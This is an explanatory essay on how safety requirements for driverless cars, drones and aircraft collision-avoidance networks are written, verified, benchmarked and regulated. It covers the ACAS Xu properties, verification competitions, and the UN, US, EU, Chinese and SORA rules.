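The evidence for a system can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Topcu and colleagues say that assurance depends on context and is "not once and for all". They want developers to state what an assurance argument does and does not guarantee, and to adapt it openly as conditions change. Leahy and colleagues suggest that the system itself should assess whether changes have weakened its original verification, and warn its users if they have. More ambitiously, it might run new simulations and update its own verification, but then someone would have to verify the software that does this.

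A simpler requirement is for the company to decide in advance which observations would invalidate the safety case and how it must respond to them. For example, a single entry into a closed lane could require the company to route the rest of its fleet away from that location within ten minutes. This might have helped Waymo, whose incidents came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. After the first incident in each group, the company could have sent an alert to all its cars at once.

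Continuing assurance must also cover fixes. According to Claims Journal, federal investigators are examining whether Waymo's software update for school buses failed, because most of the recorded violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. California's regulator also noted that entries into construction zones continued despite the corrective steps after May. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the freeway restriction will remain until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

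It is hard to say what would show that a fix has worked. The 13 spring incidents occurred on only three days within about five weeks, or roughly one group every 12 days. By the usual calculation, about five weeks of similar freeway driving without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. But the November recall counts incidents only from 1 October, more than three months after freeway service began to resume. If there were none in between, Waymo would have passed a five-week test before the problem returned. Roadworks vary with the season and the contractor, so the evidence for a fix should include tests on many layouts as well as a period without incidents.

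Authorities can also approve a system for particular uses and places, then widen or narrow the approval as evidence accumulates, much as drug regulators approve medicines in stages. California's order narrowed an approval this way, removing freeways but leaving city streets. Some laws now require monitoring after deployment, but collecting data achieves little unless somebody has specified what result would lead to a restriction.

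### Whether anyone can test such requirements

"Respond safely to anything" is no more testable than "drive safely near pedestrians", because no test can include everything and the word "safely" is undefined. A requirement is easier to test if it lists its assumptions and sets time limits for detecting when one fails and for reaching a defined state, because testers can then break each assumption deliberately and measure what happens.

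In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce faults into a system to see how it responds. They might cover a camera, delay messages, weaken the brakes or delete an object from the output of the perception software, and they do not need to imagine a realistic cause for each fault. In the Cruise case, testers did not need to foresee that another car would throw a pedestrian into the taxi's path. They could have deleted a nearby pedestrian from the tracking data just before the taxi hit a dummy and watched whether it moved afterwards.

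If a car responds correctly to 300 faults chosen at random from a defined range, testers can say with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1% of faults in that range. If 0.04% of encounters are new, as estimated earlier, a 1% failure rate would mean one mishandled new encounter in every 250,000 encounters, or one every 25,000 hours. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million hours would take about 120,000 tests without a failure, which is practical only in simulation. The calculation also assumes that the injected faults are as difficult as real surprises, and nobody can verify that in advance.

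Withheld scenarios test the response to surprises more directly. An independent team writes them, and the developers do not see them before the test. This reproduces part of the problem, because the developers don't know the scenarios, although the testers do. To test a fix for the closed-lane fault, testers could arrange cones and signs in layouts that differ from those in the recall reports. Once the developers have seen a scenario, they may adjust the software to pass it, so the testers need a steady supply of new ones. Software can generate some of them. ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing, includes an annex on constrained random testing, which searches for unknown critical scenarios by varying conditions at random within set limits.

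Neither method will find every missing assumption. Fault injection can only break assumptions somebody has listed, and a random search can only vary quantities somebody has included in the simulation. People outside the development team are probably the best source of the rest, especially those who deal with unusual events on the road. A highway patrol officer could have told Waymo's engineers how police slow down traffic, and a firefighter would know that people sometimes end up underneath cars.

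## Shared requirement sets in research

A developer who writes requirements alone may miss an assumption that others would notice, and the results are hard to compare with anyone else's. Topcu and colleagues suggest that researchers agree on common requirements and ways to evaluate systems against them. They expect these to work like datasets in machine learning, where many groups test their methods on the same labelled images and anyone can see which does best. Common requirements could lead to new techniques and give companies and regulators a reason to adopt them.

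The comparison with datasets is imperfect because a dataset's labels supply the answers, whereas nobody may know whether a system meets a difficult requirement until a verification tool determines it.

### Ten properties for collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by 3° per second. An early version looked up its advisories in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.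 It scores the five advisories, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a wrong answer somewhere between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for the networks and tried to prove them. Property 3 reads, in full:

*If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead, its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians (nearly opposite), the aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960, then "clear of conflict" shall not have the lowest score.*

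The proof method, Reluplex, relies on the networks' simple structure. Each of a network's 300 internal nodes has two possible states. It either passes its value on or, if the value is negative, outputs zero. Once every node's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard methods can analyse. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to try. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property and tries both states of a node only when it has to. Often, choosing states for about 10% of the nodes settled all the others. If the search rules out every combination, the property holds for every input in the stated range.

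Katz and colleagues applied property 3 to 42 of the networks. They left out three that cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last at least another minute. Reluplex proved the property on all 42 in 28,156 seconds, just under eight hours.

Checking property 1 took more than four days for 41 networks, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. Property 8 failed on the one network it applied to because the network disagreed with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so the fault was in the property.

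### Nine years of competition

Other researchers soon used the same properties to compare tools. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), for example, tested a new method against Reluplex and two other tools on properties 1 to 4. The yearly neural-network verification competition turned the properties into a set of 186 problems, with properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gave tools 116 seconds per problem, and the set and time limit were the same in 2026.

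*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 problems, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. At 116 seconds each, the whole set takes at most six hours. In 2017, Reluplex needed about ten days for the 166 cases it could settle. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since all three tools used graphics processors, but the shared problems clearly helped researchers measure progress.

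They also seem to have made it easier to build new tools. Vibecheck, one of the three, came second of 13 in the competition's main track, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Fixed problems with automatic scoring suit this way of working because developers can quickly see whether a change helped.

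The competition also exposes mistakes. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it, which the organisers then run through the network. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid input, including the winner, which made one such error. A false report that a property holds is more dangerous, and it is also harder to detect. The organisers can refute it if another tool finds a violation or if they already know the answer. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

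The ACAS Xu benchmark can no longer separate the best verification tools. Even a deliberately simple tool that one researcher entered as a baseline solved half of the problems. The organisers have added harder problems, including some with networks rewritten to be harder to verify without changing their behaviour. Two tools already solve all 120 problems in that set.

### What property 3 says about safety

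At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. Even if one of them began a strong turn immediately, it would move only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A network that reported "clear of conflict" at this point would obviously be faulty, so the property is a reasonable check. But proving it does not show that the network warns early enough to prevent a collision.

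The property also applies to only about one forty-millionth of the input space, measured against the full range of distances, angles and speeds in property 7. Its share of real encounters may be different. A network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy this property, but properties 6 and 10 exclude such a network because they require "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away.

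Katz and colleagues did not examine whether following the advisories avoids collisions, which they left to later work. They also noted that they could not fully guarantee the proofs because of rounding errors in the calculations.

The competition does not preserve all of the properties' original meaning. It checks property 3 on all 45 networks, including the three that Katz and colleagues deliberately left out. Most of the 47 violations probably concern property 2, which Katz and colleagues had already decided was not a safety problem. This does not affect a comparison of tools, but someone who wanted to know whether ACAS Xu was safe could easily misread the result.

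### The Lockheed Martin problems

The ACAS Xu competition starts with formulas, although engineers usually write requirements in prose first. Each of Lockheed Martin's ten challenge problems, which the company first presented in 2016, contains requirements in plain English and a model in Simulink, a program for designing and simulating control systems. The models range from a small routine with 45 blocks to a simulated aircraft and autopilot with 1,357.

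Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, translated the requirements into FRETish, NASA's restricted English, and checked the models against them. Many requirements that looked straightforward turned out to be ambiguous. One concerns "roll hold", an autopilot mode that keeps the aircraft at a chosen bank angle. If the aircraft is banked more than 30° when the mode engages, the autopilot must set the chosen angle to 30° in the same direction. The researchers needed three attempts to express this:

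| Version | When the autopilot must set the angle to 30° |
|---|---|
| 1 | At the moment when "banked more than 30°" and "mode engaged" become true together |
| 2 | At every moment when both are true |
| 3 | Only on entering the mode, if the bank is then more than 30° |

Suppose the mode engages at 20° and a gust then tips the aircraft to 35°. If "mode engaged" stays true while the mode is on, version 1 requires the autopilot to aim for 30° at the moment the bank passes 30°. Version 2 requires it to aim for 30° as long as the bank stays above 30°. Version 3 requires neither, so the autopilot can keep aiming for 20°, which is presumably what the pilot wants. A tool could prove that the autopilot meets version 1 or version 2 without revealing that the requirement itself is wrong.

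The work also uncovered undefined parts of the models, small bugs in the verification tools, and limits on what the tools could analyze. For example, two of the ten models use trigonometric functions, which the underlying solvers typically can't handle. The researchers needed only seven of FRETish's 112 sentence patterns, so a shared requirement set may not need a very rich language.

These problems, unlike ACAS Xu, were useful because they helped researchers find faults in requirements. Finding those faults matters more for safety than a faster proof, because Rushby traced many failures in aircraft software to requirements.

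### Testing control systems

Another yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for finding violations of requirements in temporal logic. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe its models, which include a car's automatic transmission, a pacemaker and an F-16 fighter with a system for avoiding the ground. The F-16 requirement is

always, from 0 to 15 seconds, altitude > 0.

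Tools search for a combination of starting roll, pitch and yaw, within set limits, that makes the aircraft crash. Most tools in this field use a numerical score, like the one for signal temporal logic, to measure how close each simulation came to a violation. One of the organisers checks every violation that a team submits.

This is a good way to compare search methods, but a failed search does not prove that the system is safe. The competition also needs requirements that systems can break, because the tools cannot find violations of a requirement that always holds. One requirement is that the car stay below a speed of 120 for its first 20 seconds, which a driver could presumably break by accelerating hard. A regulator, however, would want requirements that a well-designed system always meets.

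### A framework for a broader set

Fisher and colleagues propose a framework that separates an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The framework could help researchers decide what a common requirement set should contain. The last column below applies it to a driverless car.

| Layer | What it covers | Example from flying | Possible requirement for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Low-level control in response to the surroundings | Autopilot | Reach full braking within 0.3 s of the command |
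| Rules | Required behaviour in normal situations | Rules of the air | Restore a two-second gap within 6 s of a cut-in |
| Principles | Priorities for situations that the rules do not cover, or where breaking a rule may be right | Airmanship | Cross a solid line to avoid a collision if the other lane is clear |

Fisher and colleagues propose finding many of the requirements by studying how authorities license people for the same task. To license a pilot, authorities test some abilities and take others for granted, such as common sense and a wish to survive. Requirements for software have to cover both. The tests may also need to change, because software could memorise the answers to a written exam without being able to apply them. Fisher and colleagues suggest using scenarios that require the software to apply the knowledge.

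They also want regulators to specify how much work the system must do. An air traffic control system could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft, so its requirements must include a minimum level of traffic. Properties 6 and 10 of ACAS Xu have a similar purpose.

Most of the requirements in the three research sets belong to the reactions layer. Principles are harder to include because a benchmark needs an agreed answer, and people disagree about how to rank some risks. Researchers could start with clearer cases, such as Fisher and colleagues' example of a drone that is about to crash and can avoid a populated area only by entering an empty but forbidden one. The drone should warn air traffic control and enter the empty area. If its software represents priorities explicitly, engineers may be able to verify that it would do so. Otherwise, they can test it in simulated emergencies.

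### Optimising for the benchmark

Shared problems encourage researchers to work on whatever improves their results. In ARCH-COMP, the team behind the ATheNA tool studied each model and wrote hints about which inputs were likely to cause a violation. For one transmission requirement, the hint steers the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%, and the search ignores the requirement's own score. ATheNA is designed to use engineers' knowledge, and a company testing its own product would be sensible to do the same. But success on that problem is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on a model that nobody had studied. Ladner and colleagues also want to reduce the tuning of tools to particular benchmarks.

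The choice of problems may be a greater concern. In the neural-network competition, the teams vote on which benchmarks count towards the main track. Roughly ten of the 24 chosen in 2026 test whether small changes to an image alter a network's output. Researchers can generate such problems from any set of images, without asking what the system is for. The 45 problems in the traffic-sign benchmark, for instance, test three networks on three images each, with five sizes of change. With so few images, a network could pass every test and still miss most stop signs.

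A few benchmarks are closer to engineering practice. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, partly to bring researchers and the industry together on certification. The networks are required to be robust, but certain changes in the input must also move the estimate in the right direction, and the estimate must stay within an expected range under given conditions. Writing such requirements takes knowledge of the part, which is probably why these benchmarks are less common.

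### Adoption by regulators

No published account of these benchmarks reports that a regulator or standards body has adopted one as a basis for approval. An authority may have used one informally, but there is no evidence so far for this part of Topcu and colleagues' proposal. Researchers sometimes take requirements from standards instead. In a project described by Farrell and colleagues, researchers took limits on the distance between a robot and a person from existing safety standards, then wrote software to monitor compliance with them. The project used a simulated warehouse from a robotics competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

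Regulators have good reason to be cautious, because many research requirements apply only to one network or a few images, whereas an approval rule has to work for products that don't exist yet. Property 3 is more general, because it uses distances, angles and speeds that apply to any collision-avoidance system. But a regulator would also need to know which hazard each requirement addresses, where its numbers come from and what it leaves out.

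The most useful addition to the ACAS Xu properties would be one that requires a turn while there is still time to avoid a collision. Twenty seconds before a collision, two aircraft at the minimum speeds in property 3 are about 39,000 feet apart, well within the 60,760 feet that property 7 covers.

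## Requirements in vehicle and drone regulation

The wording of a legal requirement largely determines who decides whether a driverless car meets it, and on what evidence. Before selling a driverless taxi in the United States, a company would itself certify that the taxi passes a set of fixed tests. Under new UN rules, an authority would judge the company's argument that the taxi is safe. The EU and China combine tests with such an argument, and European drone rules require more evidence for riskier operations.

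### Fixed tests in the United States

Under US law, federal vehicle standards must be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before sale, but it can test vehicles afterwards and order a recall if they have a dangerous defect or don't meet a standard.

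In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court said that an "objective" test gives identical results when the conditions are exactly duplicated, and that compliance depends on instruments rather than people's opinions. Carmakers had challenged a standard that required automatic crash protection, which in practice meant airbags. Compliance depended on readings from a test dummy. The court accepted that the government could require technology that was not yet fully developed, but it found the description of the dummy too loose. For example, the standard did not adequately specify the flexibility of the neck, so two compliant dummies could give different readings in the same crash.

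This ruling makes it hard to write a standard for driving behaviour, because whether a careful driver would have avoided a pedestrian is a matter of opinion. NHTSA has managed it for single manoeuvres, where the result can be measured. Its 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking tests whether a car stops before touching a pedestrian dummy in defined scenarios, by day and at night. But a repeatable test has to specify the dummy's clothing, path and speed, the light and the road surface, just as the airbag standard had to specify the stiffness of a crash dummy's neck. Each added detail makes the result more repeatable but less informative about how the car would perform in other conditions.

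Fixed tests also tend to miss rare failures. A car that hits the dummy in one run out of a hundred would still pass five runs in a row 95% of the time. A manufacturer that knows the tests can also design for them. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

No federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A company could therefore sell a driverless car with ordinary controls if the car met the standards for brakes, lights and crash protection, even if its software drove badly. States could still keep the car off their roads, and NHTSA could recall it. The taxi in the example, however well it drives, cannot comply with a brake standard written for cars with pedals. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes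 NHTSA's proposal to change that standard. The agency took comments until 27 July 2026.

In the meantime, the company could apply for an exemption, for example by showing that the taxi is at least as safe overall as a car that complies. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now grants such exemptions with operating terms it can change later. The taxi might start at low speed in one district, and NHTSA could relax these terms as the software improves. This flexibility is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it replaces the objective test with case-by-case judgement.

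NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on a framework that would "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of these systems. According to comments from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US carmakers' trade body, the agency still thought in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards did not exist. NHTSA instead proposed a voluntary assessment programme, AV STEP, which it withdrew in 2026.

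NHTSA is now trying again, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants standards under which a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with a test for each, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists possible chapters on roadworks, behaviour after a crash and safety cases. The first two cover situations in which Waymo's and Cruise's cars went wrong, but manufacturers would not have to follow the guidance.

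### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation 185. Both rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative explained in the minutes quoted in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). (UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum.)

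The performance duties describe outcomes the car must achieve. It must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. It must detect and respond to relevant objects, obey traffic rules, react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. It must not cause a collision, and it must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid.

The draft text also includes more specific duties, such as requiring a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The Cruise taxi lacked a similar requirement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that such an agent may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the US, but this delay is a weak reason to move a car that may have someone underneath it.

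Other parts of the rules are less specific. They state when a car must reach a minimal risk condition, which they call a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it should get there or what state it should end in. A proposal summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would add the expectation that the car is fully stopped with its parking brake on. An organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the term "other road user", but some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The working party left the question of including animals for a later meeting, although an annex already lists animal behaviour among the things a car may encounter.

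Each manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and passing safety requirements to suppliers. An authority audits these procedures. A good audit result suggests that the company would notice a fault in the taxi's braking, but doesn't show that the taxi stops in time. The authority checks that using the safety case, in which the manufacturer must support each claim about the taxi with arguments and evidence.

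The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation will probably supply most of it, so the authority also assesses whether the simulations are credible. The draft even required documentation of the qualifications of individual staff who work on them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this extremely prescriptive and would rather assess the simulation's results. The Alliance seems right, because a close match between simulated and measured stopping distances is better evidence of a simulation's credibility than staff qualifications are.

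Manufacturers must keep monitoring autonomous vehicles after they enter service. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists the main duties: reporting critical events promptly, following up within 30 days where required, and submitting safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. Each vehicle must carry a data recorder, and the rules are based on the assumption that its software does not keep learning while it drives.

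Collisions are rare, so the European Commission has looked for measurements that give earlier warning. It tested two on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. With the better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This measurement could help a company notice that a new software release follows other cars too closely. It is much too weak to identify individual dangerous moments, because normal driving is so much more common that most alarms would be false.

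### Evidence for "shall not cause a collision"

To apply the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", an assessor first has to decide what counts as causing one. A car can contribute to a crash without being legally to blame, and according to a footnote in the draft, working out causes is complicated. For engineering purposes, it would be safer to count every collision that the vehicle could have avoided with reasonable driving, whoever is legally at fault.

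The company would then break the duty into narrower claims, such as "on city streets at up to 50 km/h, the taxi does not cause collisions with pedestrians". The table uses the braking example from earlier sections to show what an assessor might examine for that claim.

| Evidence | What it should contain | A reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Every known way in which the taxi could hit a pedestrian | Nothing about people hidden by parked vans |
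| Component requirements | Proof that perception reports pedestrians by 23 m and that the brakes reach 6 m/s² | No results for wet roads |
| Simulation | A comparison with measurements from a track | The simulated taxi stops in 23 m and the real one in 27 m |
| Road tests | A record of each collision, with its cause | A collision that nobody has explained |
| Confirmatory tests | Results in scenarios that the authority chose | The taxi touches the dummy |
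| Monitoring plan | A way to detect and report collisions in service | The taxi cannot detect light contact |

*ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body SAE, deals with the table row on road tests. If the car is in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause. If the automated driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause. Collisions after launch would go through the monitoring process, under the law of the country where they happened.

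Finding a root cause is easiest when perception, planning and braking are separate, because engineers can check which part broke its guarantee. Some newer systems use a single AI model to turn camera images into driving decisions. Japan has warned the UN working group that these "end-to-end" systems offer little insight into their decisions and that accidents involving them may be hard to reproduce or explain. A company could retrain the model on similar scenes and show that it no longer crashes in them, but this would not show what caused the original accident. Japan wants the group to consider requirements specific to such systems.

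Even complete evidence can show only that the taxi rarely causes collisions, not that it never will. Suppose the evidence shows that it causes at most one pedestrian collision in ten million hours. A thousand taxis driving ten hours a day would cover 3.65 million hours a year, so the fleet could cause a collision about every three years. The rules do not settle whether this is acceptable. One assessor might accept it because human drivers do much worse, while another might reject it because the text forbids causing collisions and the company knows which situation leads to them.

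The Alliance for Automotive Innovation proposes replacing the absolute duty with the absence of "unreasonable risk", a standard that the UN rules also use. This would match what evidence can establish, but it would not make the decision much more objective, because nobody has quantified unreasonable risk either.

### Legal effect and timing

The two UN texts differ mainly in their legal force. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, including EU members and Japan. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals, so if a German authority approved the taxi, the company could sell it in the other countries without a second approval.

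GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the US, Canada and China, none of which has joined the 1958 agreement. GTR 26 does not give anyone permission to sell a car. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and it notifies the forum if it decides it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. Canada consulted on the draft in spring 2026 and will probably amend its safety standards.

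Regulation 185, voted on in June, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect on the day of adoption. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal procedure takes longer.

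A guidance document will explain what evidence might satisfy each requirement. It adds examples and explanations but no new obligations, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the May draft. The version dated 13 November 2026 went to the forum's November session for discussion. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, so authorities may have to start assessing safety cases about two months before the guidance is agreed.

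### Tests combined with a safety case

Some rules set a few fixed tests and use a safety case for everything else. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles does this because the systems are so complex that the Commission considers performance requirements and tests insufficient without documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. In 2026 the Commission amended the regulation to cover more kinds of vehicle and bring its definitions closer to the UN's.

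UN Regulation 157, the older rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways, combines track-testable requirements with evidence that an authority must judge. For example, at any speed up to the system's maximum, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, if the expected point of impact is within 0.2 metres of the car's centreline. Engineers can stage this on a track, and two authorities should reach the same verdict. But 5 km/h is only 1.4 metres per second, and one of the studies behind IEEE 2846 recorded jaywalkers at up to 4.6 metres per second. For faster pedestrians, the manufacturer has to provide other evidence for the authority to judge.

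The 2022 EU regulation also suggests an indicative overall criterion of at most one death per ten million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may use a different measure if it can justify it. The American rate in RAND's calculation is about 3.3 deaths per ten million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. Demonstrating the EU figure by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so in practice the manufacturer would have to argue from other evidence that it meets the criterion. The authority can still compare that argument with the published figure.

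China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, adds specific tests and thresholds to requirements like the UN's. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules were based on the draft GTR but included additional and more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A Chinese authority could therefore reject the taxi for missing a threshold that the UN text does not contain, while an authority applying the UN text could approve it.

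### Evidence scaled to risk

European drone rules address how much evidence is enough, a question the car rules largely leave to the assessor. For flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need full aircraft certification, operators usually apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities.

Suppose an operator wants to inspect power lines with a drone two metres across that flies at up to 30 metres per second. It will fly out of the pilot's sight, 90 metres above farmland with at most 40 people per square kilometre. Under version 2.5 of SORA, the operator proceeds as follows:

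1. A table that combines the drone's size and speed with the number of people below gives a ground risk class of 4.
2. Low-level, uncontrolled airspace over countryside has the second-lowest of four air risk classes, known as ARC-b.
3. A second table combines these into an assurance level of III on a scale from I to VI.
4. The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, on matters such as crew training, maintenance and the drone's design. For some objectives at low levels, the operator can simply declare that it complies. At higher levels it needs more evidence, and eventually an outside check.

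Each level also has a tolerable rate of losing control of the flight, which falls tenfold from one level to the next. The table compares the farmland flight with one over a town. The last row uses the usual calculation for failure-free testing at 95% confidence.

| | Farmland | Farmland, with parachute | Town | Town, with parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per km² | 40 | 40 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
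| Ground risk class | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Air risk class | ARC-b | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-c |
| Assurance level | III | II | V | IV |
| Tolerable losses of control | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Test flying without a failure | 3,000 hours | 300 hours | 300,000 hours | 30,000 hours |

The parachute lowers the ground risk by one class. A better one would not help much over the town, because the risk to other aircraft there keeps the assurance level at IV.

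Operators benefit because they can work out the required level before applying and see how changing the drone or the route would affect it. However, the steps between classes are crude. If the farmland had 51 people per square kilometre instead of 49, the assurance level would rise from III to IV and the required test flying from 3,000 hours to 30,000, although the danger would be almost the same.

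Regulators also use SORA to approve an operation, not the sale of a drone. NHTSA is moving in that direction for cars with its adjustable exemptions. A risk scale for cars, similar to SORA's, might use speed and the number of pedestrians. A campus shuttle at 15 km/h has about a tenth of the kinetic energy per kilogram of a taxi at 50 km/h, yet the UN rules require a safety case for both without specifying how much less evidence the shuttle needs. The carmakers' alliance wants validation to depend on risk, and SORA suggests that regulators could write such a scale.

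### The case for outcome-based rules

Rules that describe outcomes leave room for new designs. If a rule ten years ago had required separate perception and planning software, it would have excluded end-to-end systems before anyone knew how well they worked. AAMVA (2026), the association of US state licensing agencies, supports the UN draft because it specifies what a car must achieve rather than which sensors or algorithms it should use.

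The other advantage of a safety case is that the manufacturer must deal with known dangers that the tests miss. An authority can run only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of conditions on a track. Under a rule that only requires passing those tests, a manufacturer has met its legal duty even if its engineers know of another danger.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, gives safety cases some structure without prescribing particular tests or setting a pass mark for safety. Philip Koopman led the first draft. The standard contains long lists of topics that a safety case should address, including known pitfalls, and grades them by how freely a developer can omit them. A developer cannot omit a mandatory topic and must give a written reason for omitting a "highly recommended" one. The lists can help developers notice missing assumptions, because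 a lesson from one company's accident can be added as a prompt for all the others. The developer still decides what evidence is good enough for each topic, subject to an independent assessment.

### Objections from both directions

In public comments on the UN draft, consumer advocates as well as industry object strongly to this approach. Consumer Reports (2026), a US non-profit that tests products, considers the comparison with a human driver insufficient without objective criteria. It warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", in which only the manufacturer decides whether its car is safe enough. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, a kind of requirement that the UN text lacks, and another 20% supported it somewhat.

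The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting GTR 26 but listed many reservations. It points out that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, while the draft never specifies how many scenarios are sufficient, and it fears an "infinite test space". It also objects that the rules on safety management and simulation are too detailed. These complaints are consistent, because the alliance wants measurable outcomes and the freedom to choose how to achieve them. But nobody has yet agreed on measurements for driving in general, which is largely why the UN rules depend so much on process.

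The choice of who reviews the safety case matters a great deal when developers write their own criteria. The draft requires an independent review but, according to the alliance, doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The alliance wants to allow staff from a separate department. AAMVA wants a third-party reviewer and public summaries that omit confidential information. An outside reviewer seems preferable, at least for a new system. Cruise's staff thought the kind of accident its taxi had was unrealistic, and colleagues in another department may well have agreed.

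The alliance warns that in the US, lawyers could obtain a safety case and use it against the company after a crash. A company that expects this may describe its system's weaknesses less frankly, which would defeat the purpose of the document. The alliance asks for protection against having internal safety analyses used as admissions in court. Limited protection may be worthwhile if the regulator still sees everything, but a company that knew of a serious danger and ignored it should not be able to hide that from the people it injured.

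Differences between assessors matter most under Regulation 185, because one approval gives access to many markets. A manufacturer could seek approval from the authority it expects to be most lenient. At the January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative replied that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals. A country could therefore have to accept a safety case that its own authority is not equipped to judge. The alliance doubts that any country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects, though the alliance has an interest in avoiding review before sale.

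A short list of public tests shared by every country would reduce these differences without removing the safety case. A car that failed any of the tests could not be sold, however good its safety case was. The authority could also test cars on scenarios it had not published. The UN draft allows confirmatory tests but lets each country decide whether to run them. The alliance suggests auditing the manufacturer's own tests instead, which would be cheaper but would not reveal situations the manufacturer had failed to consider.

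### What remains for national authorities

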